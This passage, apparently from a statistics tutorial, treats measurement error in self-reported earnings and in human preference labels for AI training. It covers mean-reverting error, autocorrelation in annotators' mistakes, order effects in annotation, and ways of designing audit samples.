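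Unemployment also affected the errors themselves. Workers who had been out of work for much of 1982 tended to over-report their earnings, perhaps because they gave their pay for a normal year. Long-serving workers had lost less time, so the survey understated how much earnings rose with each year at the company (1.1% instead of 1.4%). In 1986 the survey was roughly right about the gain from each year at the company but overstated the gain from each year of education (2.5% instead of 1.8%), so a correction estimated from the 1982 data would have been wrong for 1986.

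The worst results were for hourly pay, which researchers often calculate by dividing reported annual earnings by reported annual hours. About two-thirds of the variance in this measure was error. The logarithm of hourly pay is log earnings minus log hours, so the arithmetic is the same as for changes. True earnings and true hours were correlated at 0.86 to 0.88, so the subtraction removed most of the true variation. The errors in the two answers were correlated at 0.41 in 1986 and −0.17 in 1982, so much less of the error cancelled.

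The same problem can arise when an annotator scores two AI responses separately and the developer subtracts the scores. If the responses are similar in quality, the difference may be mostly error. Subtraction removes leniency that raises both scores equally, but it doesn't remove the error from misreading one response.

### Errors that pull towards the middle

In Bound and Krueger's data, men's reporting errors were also correlated with their true earnings, which the textbook assumption rules out. Men with high earnings tended to under-report them and men with low earnings tended to over-report them, a pattern called mean-reverting error. The correlation between error and true earnings was stronger than −0.40 in both years. For 1977, men whose true earnings were 1% higher reported earnings only about 0.8% higher.

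Mean-reverting error compresses the differences between people, which partly offsets the spread that errors add. To measure the effect, let C be the covariance between the error and the truth, which is negative here. The slope that predicts true earnings from reported earnings is:

(V + C) / (V + E + 2C)

For men in 1977, V was 0.529, E was 0.116 and C was −0.104, which gives a slope of 0.97. A 10% difference between two men's answers therefore corresponded to a true difference of about 9.7% on average. If C were zero, the slope would equal the reliability ratio of 0.82. For changes in earnings, mean reversion raised the slope from 0.65 to 0.78.

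Even with a slope near 1, individual errors were just as large as before, and the answers still explained only about 78% of the variance in true earnings. Once the errors depend on the truth, the slope is no longer a share of variance, so it can exceed 1, as it did for men in 1976.

Mean reversion makes reported earnings a better predictor of other things, but it distorts studies of what determines earnings. If reported earnings rise by only 0.8% for each 1% rise in true earnings, a study will underestimate the effect of training on earnings by about a fifth, even with a very large sample. Bound and colleagues estimated this understatement at 10% to 17% in the manufacturing company.

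Bricker and Engelhardt (2007), in *Measurement Error in Earnings Data in the Health and Retirement Study*, tested for the same pattern. They matched 1991 earnings reported by 2,670 men and 2,935 women, mostly in their fifties, to employers' W-2 tax forms. These records were capped at $125,000, but only 54 men and one woman had earned more, so the data hardly needed a correction for capping. For each additional 1% of true earnings, the error fell by about 0.3% for both sexes, which is stronger mean reversion than Bound and Krueger had found for men.

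Bricker and Engelhardt's result for women weakens one of Bound and Krueger's arguments. Random errors in payroll records would create a false appearance of mean reversion, and later studies have found that administrative records do contain errors. Bound and Krueger argued against this explanation partly because they found almost no mean reversion among women, whose records were presumably no more accurate than men's.

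Some of the mean reversion in the later study came from values the survey filled in, based on similar respondents, when people did not state their earnings. Without these cases, the slope of error on earnings weakened from about −0.30 to −0.24 for men and from −0.29 to −0.24 for women. With earnings in dollars instead of logarithms, men's error fell by only 10 cents for each extra dollar earned, or 4 cents without the filled-in values. Bricker and Engelhardt examined each year separately and left the persistence of errors to future work.

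Any mistakes in preference labels cause some mean reversion. If a pair is coded 1 when the first response is better and 0 when the second is, a wrong label is always too low when the truth is 1 and too high when it is 0. With the running example's error rates (s = 0.84 and f = 0.24), the average error is −0.16 when the truth is 1 and +0.24 when it is 0, so the slope of error on truth is −0.40. If one model's true win rate is 10 points higher than another's, the labels will show a gap of only 6 points, even if annotators judge both models equally well.

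### When there is no record for each person

Self-reports can be accurate on average and still contain large errors about particular events. The manufacturing company's records contained 487 spells of unemployment, but workers reported only 34% of them, and only 63% of those that lasted 29 weeks or more. Yet the workers' estimates of their total unemployment in each year were roughly unbiased. Bound and colleagues could detect both patterns because they had a record for every worker.

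Researchers have no such record when people estimate what would have happened otherwise. For example, a programmer who says that an AI tool saved two hours is comparing the actual time with a time that nobody observed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested such estimates with a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task.

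Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, reports that the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24% and afterwards believed it had sped them up by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) later gave the interval for this estimate as 2% to 39% longer. The developers were therefore wrong by about 40 percentage points on average, and by at least 20 even at the favourable end of the interval.

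Randomisation makes this comparison possible because the tasks with and without AI are alike on average. The difference in average times estimates the true average effect, which the researchers can compare with the average belief. But no developer completed the same task both ways, so the trial doesn't reveal how wrong any single estimate was. Suppose everyone believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The average result would be the same in either of these cases:

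- AI lengthened every developer's tasks by 19%, so everyone was wrong by 39 points.
- AI lengthened half of the developers' tasks by 58% and cut the other half's by 20%, so half were exactly right and half were wrong by 78 points.

Developers completed about 15 tasks each on average, seven or eight under each condition, which is too few for separate estimates for each developer to help. If task times typically vary by a factor of two, one developer's estimated effect would be uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. That is too imprecise to show whether errors were mean-reverting or whether the same people would overestimate again.

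The direction of the bias can also differ between settings. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, on a short standard task. Participants with the tool finished 56% faster but estimated a gain of only about 35%. Correcting their estimates with METR's figure would have made them less accurate.

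METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes both results probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, which random assignment could not correct for.

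In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR knows of no study besides its 2025 trial that compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and measure. The bias in the self-reports of that trial's 16 developers, who used early-2025 tools, is therefore the only direct evidence for correcting the survey answers, and it comes from different people, tools and tasks.

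## Measuring autocorrelation in annotators' errors

The earnings surveys measured how far a person's error in one year persisted into the next. A developer can measure the same persistence between an annotator's successive labels, which are about a minute apart. Errors that come in runs suggest lapses of attention, which shorter sessions might prevent, while a constant high error rate suggests that the annotator needs training.

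### From mismatches to a correlation

The developer lists one annotator's labels in the order she made them, and writes 1 for each label that differs from the reference and 0 for each label that matches. This list is the error series. If p is the noise rate, the correlation between errors k labels apart, or at lag k, is:

r(k) = [P(both wrong) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

P(both wrong) is the share of label pairs k positions apart in which both labels are wrong. If errors were independent, that share would be p², so the numerator is the excess over that value. The denominator is the variance of the error series.

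Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and both labels are wrong in 6% of adjacent pairs. Independent errors would give 4%, so the correlation at lag 1 is:

(0.06 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.125

A label is wrong 30% of the time after a wrong label (0.06 / 0.20) and 17.5% of the time after a right one (0.14 / 0.80). The difference, 0.125, equals the correlation.

The random audit in the running example is almost useless for measuring autocorrelation. A draw of 1,000 labels from 50,000 contains only about 20 adjacent pairs, and a correlation estimated from 20 pairs has a standard error of about 0.22. The developer needs about 500 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.125, which means deliberately auditing neighbouring labels.

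### Separating serial dependence from annotator differences and drift

Differences between annotators also produce a correlation. In the earlier example, half of the annotators err at random on 10% of comparisons and the other half on 30%. Both labels in a pair are wrong 1% of the time for the accurate half and 9% of the time for the rest, or 5% overall. The pooled correlation is:

(0.05 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.0625

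The distance between the two labels does not enter this calculation, so the correlation is 0.0625 at every lag.

The correlation between an annotator's errors weakens as the labels get further apart. If each error depended only on whether the previous label was wrong, a correlation of 0.125 at lag 1 would fall to 0.016 at lag 2 and 0.002 at lag 3. Lapses of attention that last for several comparisons would make the correlation fall more slowly, perhaps by a fifth at each lag.

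Drift is a change in the error rate over the course of a session. Suppose every annotator's error rate climbs steadily from 10% on the first of 50 comparisons to 30% on the last. The three patterns then give these correlations:

| Cause of the correlation | Lag 1 | Lag 5 | Lag 10 | Lag 20 | Lag 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses of attention | 0.125 | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Differences between annotators | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
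| Drift from 10% to 30% | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.011 | −0.003 | −0.041 |

Real data can mix all three. If the correlation starts at 0.18 and settles at 0.06 as the lag grows, the 0.06 probably reflects differences between annotators and the remaining 0.12 reflects serial dependence. If the correlation stays flat within a session but disappears between sessions by the same annotator, a bad day is a more likely cause than a lasting habit.

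Drift barely affects the correlation at lag 1, even though the error rate triples. With 1,000 adjacent pairs, the standard error would be about 0.03, so the developer could not distinguish 0.021 from zero. But the error rates in the two halves of the session would be 15% and 25%, a difference the developer could easily detect with 500 audited labels from each half. The developer should therefore look for drift by plotting the error rate against position in the session.

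A regression can estimate all three effects together:

log-odds that label t by annotator i is wrong = α(i) + γ × e(t − 1) + δ × t

Here α(i) is annotator i's own error level, e(t − 1) is 1 if the previous label was wrong and 0 otherwise, and t is the position in the session. A positive γ means errors tend to follow errors, and a positive δ means the error rate rises during the session. In the example with two groups of annotators, γ would be positive without the α(i) terms and zero with them.

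Estimating an annotator's level from a short series biases the measured autocorrelation downward. Deviations from a person's own average must sum to zero, so a positive deviation at one position makes the others slightly negative on average. Even for random errors, this gives an expected correlation of −1/(T − 1) in a series of T labels, or −0.11 for ten labels and −0.02 for 50. The shuffling test described earlier avoids the problem because it compares the observed correlation with those of shuffled series, which have the same bias, instead of with zero. Shuffling a whole session also removes any drift, but shuffling only within blocks of about ten labels preserves most of it.

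Errors can also cluster because difficult items arrive together. If the labelling software serves 30 hard coding questions in a row, errors will cluster there without any change in the annotators. Presenting items in random order prevents this. If the data already exist, the developer can check whether other annotators made mistakes on the same items.

### Error series from real annotators

*Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014) uses two imaginary workers to show why overall accuracy isn't enough. Each gets five labels out of ten right, but Alice alternates between right and wrong answers, while Bob gets the first four wrong and the last four right. The lag-1 correlation is −1 for Alice's errors and 0.33 for Bob's. Bob may have had a long lapse or been learning the task, and ten labels are too few to tell which.

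Jung and colleagues model each worker's accuracy with a hidden state x that changes from one label to the next:

x(t) = c + φ × x(t − 1) + random noise

The probability of a correct label is sigmoid(x(t)), where x(t) is the worker's state at time t and φ sets how strongly each state depends on the last. When φ is close to 1, good and bad spells last a long time. When it is 0, each state is independent of the last, and when it is negative, the worker tends to alternate between good and bad states. The model was fitted to 63 workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. They had given an average of 163 labels each, and the correct answers were known. The model predicted whether a worker's next label would be correct more accurately than the worker's accuracy up to that point did. The order of errors therefore carried information, though some of it may have come from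 drift.

Tracking a worker this way uses up reference answers quickly. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease explore two ways to use fewer. One uses all the reference answers at the start to fit the model, and the other adds some periodically to update it.

Annotators whose accuracy falls by similar amounts can have very different patterns of errors over time. In the image-labelling dataset that Mou and colleagues analysed, 2,571 people each labelled 200 images with known answers, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. Only 18 people (0.7%) lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered. Comparing halves detects a lasting collapse but would miss a temporary lapse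 that straddled the midpoint.

The other annotators stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain these declines. Chance may explain a few of them, because a person with a steady 20% error rate would lose more than ten points about 3% of the time.

Some published correlations look much larger because they describe averages. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) picked two workers with more than 50,000 labels each on a commercial platform and found correlations above 0.3 at short lags. But it correlated each worker's accuracy on whole sets of tasks, with lags counted in sets. Averaging removes most of the random variation in single labels, so a tiny dependence between labels can produce a much larger correlation between sets. If any two labels by a worker had errors correlated at only 0.01, the worker's accuracy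 on two sets of 100 labels would be correlated at 0.5. The reference answers were also partly circular, since the platform inferred them from the workers' labels with some help from expert supervisors.

### Dependence on the previous label

A larger body of evidence concerns the previous label, whether or not it was an error. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, fitted this regression to several datasets:

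label(t) = β₀ + β₁ × label(t − 1) + β₂ × gold(t) + random noise

The gold term is the reference for the current item. If annotators judged each item only on its merits, β₁ would be zero. A positive β₁ could mean that they anchor on their previous score. A negative β₁ could mean that a good item makes the next one look worse, or that an annotator who has just answered "true" expects the next answer to be "false".

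Two of the datasets have yes-or-no answers and expert references. For textual entailment, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, in batches of 20. For event ordering, they judged which of two events happened first, in batches of ten. Mathur and colleagues used a logistic version of the regression that also controlled for how often each worker answered "true" overall.

| Task | All workers | Without workers who repeated one label throughout | Workers at least 60% accurate |
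|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | −0.102 | −0.192 | −0.169 |
| Event ordering | 0.198 | −0.511 | −0.567 |

The paper's text reports a small negative autocorrelation among all workers in both tasks, but its table gives a positive coefficient for event ordering. A positive sign is plausible, because workers who repeat one label throughout would push the coefficient up. Neither coefficient for all workers is statistically significant, but all four in the other columns are.

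The effect in event ordering is large. If an accurate worker has a 50% chance of answering "true" after a "false", a coefficient of −0.567 means a 36% chance after a "true". The same calculation gives 46% for textual entailment. Event ordering is more like a preference comparison because workers choose between two options. If preference annotators behaved the same way, they would lean towards the second response after picking the first in the previous pair, but that remains to be tested.

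The results for machine translation went in the opposite direction. Workers rated how well each of 100 translations preserved the meaning of a reference translation, using a 100-point sliding scale. Higher scores followed higher scores, though only slightly among workers who had passed the quality checks:

| Workers | Whole session | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
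| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected for poor quality | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

Among the good and moderate workers, the dependence fell by about two-thirds or more over the session, the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were learning how to use the scale. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, formalize a similar idea in a model where a score depends on how an item ranks among those the evaluator has already seen. Early in the sequence, the evaluator has few items to compare. A preference annotator always has two responses to compare, so this problem may matter less for choosing the better response than for rating how much better it is.

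Averaging over more workers did not remove the bias. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when it followed a highly scored translation than when it followed a poorly scored one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers still left a gap of 0.12. All of the workers saw the translations in the same order, so the preceding item shifted their scores in the same direction. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order, which turns this shared error into noise that averaging can reduce.

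The translation task had no expert reference. Its "gold" score was the average score from at least 15 good workers, so it contained some of the same order effect. Controlling for that average probably makes β₁ look smaller than it is.

### Why a dependent label need not be a dependent error

An annotator's labels can depend on her previous label even if her errors are not autocorrelated. Suppose she leans towards whichever position, first or second, she did not choose last time. After choosing the first response, she errs on 30% of pairs in which the first is better and 10% of pairs in which the second is better. These rates swap after she chooses the second. If the developer randomises the order of the responses, her chance of an error is 20% whatever she did before, so the correlation between her errors is zero.

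Errors can also be autocorrelated when β₁ is zero. Suppose another annotator sometimes stops reading and clicks at random for ten comparisons. His errors cluster in those stretches, so they are positively autocorrelated. But random clicks favour neither side, so his previous label doesn't help predict his next one, and β₁ is zero.

A developer who wants to detect both habits therefore needs both analyses. Shorter sessions might help the annotator who stops reading but would do little for the one who keeps switching sides.

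### When the labels change but the truth is unknown

A study can also show that labels change over a session without showing whether they become more or less accurate. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed 44,550 annotations by 908 people, who each judged a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The tweets were in random order, so the later ones should have been no milder on average. Yet the fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled as hate speech, and about 4.5 points less likely to be labelled as offensive language.

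The annotators may have grown tired and missed more hate speech, or they may have become more experienced and raised fewer false alarms. Without reference labels, we can't tell which explanation is right. The tweets did have older labels from another project, but Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), who collected the new annotations for *Annotation Sensitivity*, did not treat them as the truth. They saw no reason to think the older labels were more correct than the new ones, and they noted that the truth is hard to define for hate speech.

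The published standard errors also understate the uncertainty in the decline. Those errors, 0.00015 and 0.00016 per position, are what 44,550 independent annotations would give. But about 15 people labelled each tweet, and they all saw it at the same position. If a few very hateful tweets happened to come early, all 15 annotators would contribute to the apparent decline. If, for example, labels of the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large, and only the decline in offensive-language labels would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order limits their conclusions and that a failure of randomisation could have produced the slopes.

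Runs of identical labels are also ambiguous. The runs in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, averaging 1.7 to 1.9 labels, are not much longer than chance would produce. The final dataset of tweets is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and independent labels in those proportions would produce runs averaging about 1.6. An annotator who started using one label for 60% of tweets and the others for 30% and 10% would produce runs averaging about 1.85 without any dependence on the previous label. Agreement between annotators fell much more clearly, from a chance-corrected score of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, but low agreement doesn't show who was wrong.

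A change in an annotator's standard between sessions can also look like gradual drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, annotators marked examples they found annoying. One annotator marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch and the annotator's standard changed between them, but a single trend line through both would show steady drift.

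### Preference data and the rater-state hypothesis

No published study appears to have measured autocorrelated errors in preference labels. The nearest evidence concerns inconsistency. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, as described earlier, average ratings also moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. But annotators can contradict themselves without one mistake making the next more likely.

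Methods for monitoring preference annotators may also overlook changes over time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes checking them with test questions. One version of its model represents an annotator's commitment to the task as a single number. Someone who reads 40 comparisons carefully and guesses on the next ten could receive much the same number as someone who is slightly careless throughout.

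Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that preference labels might change over time because of rater state shifts, which they define as sustained changes in an annotator's emotional state or attention. If a shift affects which response the annotator prefers, the label partly reflects that state as well as the quality of the responses. They suggest that annotators under prolonged strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support over responses that move on to practical advice.

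They describe two ways in which this could happen, which would leave different patterns in the data:

- Annotators might carry strain over from other work, such as labelling violent or abusive material. Their preferences would then depend on earlier assignments, possibly after a delay.
- Distressing prompts might affect annotators during the preference task itself. Their preferences would then drift within a session as they saw more of those prompts.

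Either pattern could have another explanation. For example, a batch with more prompts about grief may contain more cases in which a warm response is better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore say that an analysis must control for the topic, the model that wrote the responses and any changes to the guidelines. The hypothesis becomes less likely if preferences are stable after these controls, or if annotators can be identified and show no drift within sessions.

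The paper reports no measured effects, and the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. The paper illustrates what would happen if errors within groups of 200 annotators had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2, but according to the paper, nobody has directly measured this correlation for preference annotators.

The planned pilot study would not test the cause either. It would collect five responses to each of 200 prompts from three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model, saved after successive stages of training. Software would then measure features such as how soon each response validates the user's feelings and how often it redirects them to practical help. This could show whether the measurements are reliable and whether emotional style differs between versions. But GPT-4o, an AI model, rated the new comparisons used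 in the middle stage, so a difference between versions would not show that strain had affected human annotators.

The prediction most directly about annotators is that the more distressing content they have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation. Testing it requires each annotator's labels over time and a record of what they had seen, data that companies rarely publish. Even with these data, differences in preference could reflect differences in tasks, since annotators with more exposure may have received different ones. A controlled experiment could avoid this problem by comparing preferences under neutral and stressful conditions, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that it would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

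## Choosing which labels to audit

A developer who can pay for 1,000 audits must choose which of the 50,000 labels to check. Choosing them at random is a safe way to estimate the noise rate, but it doesn't use what the developer already knows about where errors are likely, and it is nearly useless for detecting runs of errors. Other designs do better on one of these points but usually do worse on another.

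### Known chances and weights

Suppose the developer buys a second label for every pair, from a different annotator. The two annotators agree on 40,000 pairs and disagree on 10,000. They share some mistakes, so a label can be wrong even when both agree on it. The true figures, which the developer doesn't know, are:

| | Pairs | Original label wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 40,000 | 5,000 | 12.5% |
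| Annotators disagree | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| All pairs | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% |

The developer decides to concentrate on the disputes and audits 500 random pairs from each group. An agreed pair then has a 1.25% chance of an audit and a disputed pair has a 5% chance. If the auditor finds 60 errors among the agreed pairs and 250 among the disputed ones, the raw share of errors is 31%, which is far too high. To correct it, the developer weights each audited label by one over its chance of selection, so an agreed pair counts 80 times and a disputed pair 20 times:

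60 × 80 + 250 × 20 = 9,800 wrong labels, or 19.6%

The weights cancel out differences in the labels' chances of being audited. A wrong label with chance π of being audited adds 1/π to the total if the auditor checks it and nothing otherwise, so it adds π × 1/π = 1 on average. The total therefore equals the number of wrong labels on average, whatever chances the developer chose, as long as none is zero. A label that could never be audited adds nothing, even if it is wrong, and no weight on the other labels can make up for it.

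Giving some pairs a very small chance of being audited is almost as bad as giving them none. If the developer audited 990 disputed pairs and only ten agreed ones, each audited agreed pair would represent 4,000 pairs in the estimate. One more error among those ten would raise the estimated noise rate by 8 percentage points.

The developer also has to know each label's chance of being audited, which means fixing these chances in advance and then auditing every label drawn. If an auditor skips pairs that take too long, the chance for hard pairs falls by an unknown amount, so the weights can't correct for it and the estimated noise rate will probably be too low.

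Unequal chances of selection also distort the confusion matrix. *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) explains that the error rates an audit can validly estimate depend on whether the researcher sampled by the true value, by the recorded value or at random. Suppose the developer audits 200 labels that say "first preferred" and 800 that say "second preferred". With the error rates used so far, the first response would truly be better in about 156 of the 200 and 139 of the 800. The unweighted table would put s, the chance of choosing the first response when it is better, at 53% instead of 84%. The table would still correctly estimate the probability that the first response is better given each label, because the developer sampled at random among labels of each kind.

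### Errors on which annotators agree

An audit of only the disputed pairs misses the errors in labels that annotators agreed on. In the table above, an expert who checked all 10,000 disputed pairs would find 5,000 errors and miss the other 5,000. A developer who assumed that the agreed labels were right would report 10% noise, half the true rate.

Medical researchers have made the same mistake when comparing a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. In discrepant analysis, they used a third test to settle the cases where the first two disagreed and assumed that both were right wherever they agreed. The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, advised against this in its 2007 guidance, using an invented example of 220 patients. The two tests agree on 211 patients, but both are wrong about seven of them. They disagree on the other nine, and the new test is wrong about one of those,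 so checking only the disagreements finds one of its eight errors.

After the third test settles the disputes, the apparent agreement between the new test and its comparison rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test is right for only 96.4% of patients. Settling disputes can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so even a coin flip would raise the figure, as the FDA points out.

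Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, rejected discrepant analysis outright, and *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that it usually makes a test look better than it is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showed that settling disputes always raises the accuracy estimates, but that the original estimates are also biased and either set can be closer to the truth.

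Their remedy is to also check some of the cases where the tests agree. In their hypothetical example, two imperfect tests sort 3,000 specimens into four groups, and a perfect test then checks 200 from each group. By their calculation, these 800 checks estimate the new test's sensitivity as precisely as 1,450 checks on specimens drawn without regard to group.

A more general problem, called verification bias, arises whenever the first result affects who gets checked. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, reanalysed a study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy to check for cancer. The test detected 78.8% of cancers among those 88, but correcting for verification bias lowered the estimated detection rate to 29.2%.

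The reported figures imply that about 55% of patients with a positive result had a biopsy, compared with 6% of those with a negative result. Each missed cancer found by biopsy therefore represented about 16 patients, while each detected cancer represented fewer than two. The biopsies found only seven missed cancers, so the corrected estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 18% to 55% from the weighting method. It also relies on the assumption that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to do a biopsy was unrelated to whether they had cancer. Doctors may well have chosen patients with other symptoms. A developer who draws the audit sample at random within each group doesn't need this assumption.

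### Sampling for autocorrelation

The random audit yields only about 20 of the 49,000 adjacent pairs because the chance of checking both labels in a pair is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Auditing 20 whole sessions would cover 980 pairs for the same money.

Whole sessions give a much less precise noise rate, however. Suppose each audited cluster has m labels, the variance of a single error is v = p(1 − p), and the average correlation between two errors in the same cluster is c. The variance of the number of errors in a cluster is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to cv:

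mv + m(m − 1)cv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)c]

If the errors were independent, the variance would be mv. Clustering multiplies this by the factor in brackets, called the design effect. With whole sessions and c = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, so 1,000 audits give about as much precision as 290 random ones. The margin of error on a 20% noise rate grows from 2.5 to 4.6 points. Even a weak correlation matters in a large cluster, because each label's error is correlated with those of 49 others.

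Smaller clusters avoid most of this loss. The table compares four ways of spending 1,000 audits, with c = 0.05 throughout and each pair or run of five taken from a different session:

| Design | Adjacent pairs | Pairs ten labels apart | Design effect | Worth in random audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random labels | about 20 | about 16 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 500 adjacent pairs | 500 | 0 | 1.05 | 952 |
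| 200 runs of five | 800 | 0 | 1.20 | 833 |
| 20 whole sessions | 980 | 800 | 3.45 | 290 |

Neighbouring errors are probably more strongly correlated than errors at opposite ends of a session, so the table slightly overstates the value of short clusters. But even if the correlation between neighbours were 0.18, the 500 pairs would be worth about 850 random audits. That is a small loss of precision in exchange for enough pairs to detect the correlation of 0.125 in the earlier example.

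If the developer draws pairs of adjacent labels by picking a 50-label session and then a random starting position from 1 to 49, each middle label belongs to two possible pairs, but the first and last labels belong to only one each. Those two labels are half as likely to be audited as the others, so they need twice the weight. Without this weighting, the estimated noise rate would be slightly too low if annotators make most of their mistakes at the very end of a session.

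To measure how quickly the correlation fades, the developer could audit some pairs that are five, ten or twenty labels apart, since adjacent pairs cover only one distance. Each distance would then have fewer pairs. Whole sessions cover every distance up to 49, but they come from at most 20 people, so one careless annotator can dominate the results. If each person contributes only one session, the developer also can't distinguish an annotator's lasting habit from a problem specific to that session.

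Measuring differences between annotators requires pairs of labels by the same person from different sessions, and the random audit supplies enough of them. If 100 annotators each worked ten sessions, the audit would contain about 4,500 such pairs, enough to estimate the correlation between their errors with a standard error of roughly 0.015. This is precise enough to easily detect the correlation of 0.0625 produced by the two groups with error rates of 10% and 30%, although ten labels per person are too few to identify the careless annotators.

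A developer who wants to measure all three could audit 500 pairs of adjacent labels, taking five pairs from each annotator, each from a different session. This loses very little precision on the noise rate and provides both neighbouring labels and comparisons across sessions.

### Dividing the audit between groups

When labels fall into groups with different error rates, the developer can choose how many to audit in each. For a given total cost, the most precise estimate of the overall noise rate comes from making the number of audits in each group proportional to:

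group size × √[p(1 − p)] / √(cost per audit)

Here p is the group's error rate. A group should get more audits if it is large, if its error rate is close to 50%, or if it is cheap to check. In the example with two annotators, if audits cost the same in both groups, they should be split in proportion to 40,000 × 0.33 for the agreed pairs and 10,000 × 0.50 for the disputed ones. That gives about 726 audits of agreed pairs and 274 of disputed ones.

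The best split lowers the margin of error only slightly, from 2.5 points to 2.3, and an equal split would do no better than a plain random draw. Disputed labels are more often wrong, but the agreed group is four times as large, so uncertainty about its error rate matters more. If only 2% of agreed labels were wrong, the best split would be close to equal and as precise as a random audit more than twice the size. If disputes took four times as long to settle, their share of the audits should fall from 27% to 16%.

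The formula depends on error rates that the developer doesn't know until after the audit. Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues (*Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*, 2023) deal with this by auditing in two waves. They spend half of the budget on a first sample, use it to estimate the unknown rates, and then choose where to spend the other half. They also set a minimum number of audits for every group. Their method is meant for medical databases such as one at an HIV clinic in Nashville, where checking the records of about 4,000 patients costs more than $60,000 a year.

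The best allocation depends heavily on the purpose of the audit. Lotspeich and colleagues want to estimate how strongly two error-prone variables are associated, for example whether tuberculosis patients with a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis are more likely to complete treatment. In their illustration, they divide 400 audits among four groups totaling 10,000 records. The largest group, with 5,297 records, gets 11 audits, while the smallest, with 918, gets 191. This allocation would usually be very poor for a developer who only wanted to estimate an overall error rate.

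### More labels or more audits

A developer who hasn't collected the labels yet can also choose how to divide the budget between labels and audits. Statisticians call this design double sampling: a cheap, fallible method classifies every item, and an expensive, accurate one classifies a random subset. Suppose the aim is to estimate p, the share of pairs in which the first response is truly better, from n labels of which m are audited. The best available estimate has a variance of approximately:

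p(1 − p) × [(1 − K)/m + K/n]

K is the squared correlation between the label and the truth. It is 1 if the labels are perfect and audits are unnecessary, and 0 if the labels are guesses and only the audits are informative. In the running example K is 0.36, so even unlimited labels would reduce the variance of the audit-only estimate by only 36%.

The most precise division of a fixed budget has:

m/n = √[(1 − K)/K × (cost of a label / cost of an audit)]

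If a label costs $1 and an audit costs $20, the developer should audit about 30% of the labels. Collecting 50,000 labels and auditing 1,000 of them costs $70,000 and gives a margin of 2.5 points. About 10,100 labels and 3,000 audits cost the same and give a margin of 1.5 points. Spending everything on 3,500 audits would give a margin of 1.7 points, so at these prices the cheap labels narrow the margin only a little.

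If an audit costs less than about nine times as much as a label of this quality, the developer should skip the cheap labels and audit everything. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) reports results that fit this calculation. With two equally common answers and labels that are 80% accurate, using only the accurate method was better when it cost five times as much as the cheap one, and double sampling was better when it cost 25 times as much. With 95% accurate labels, double sampling was already better at five times the cost.

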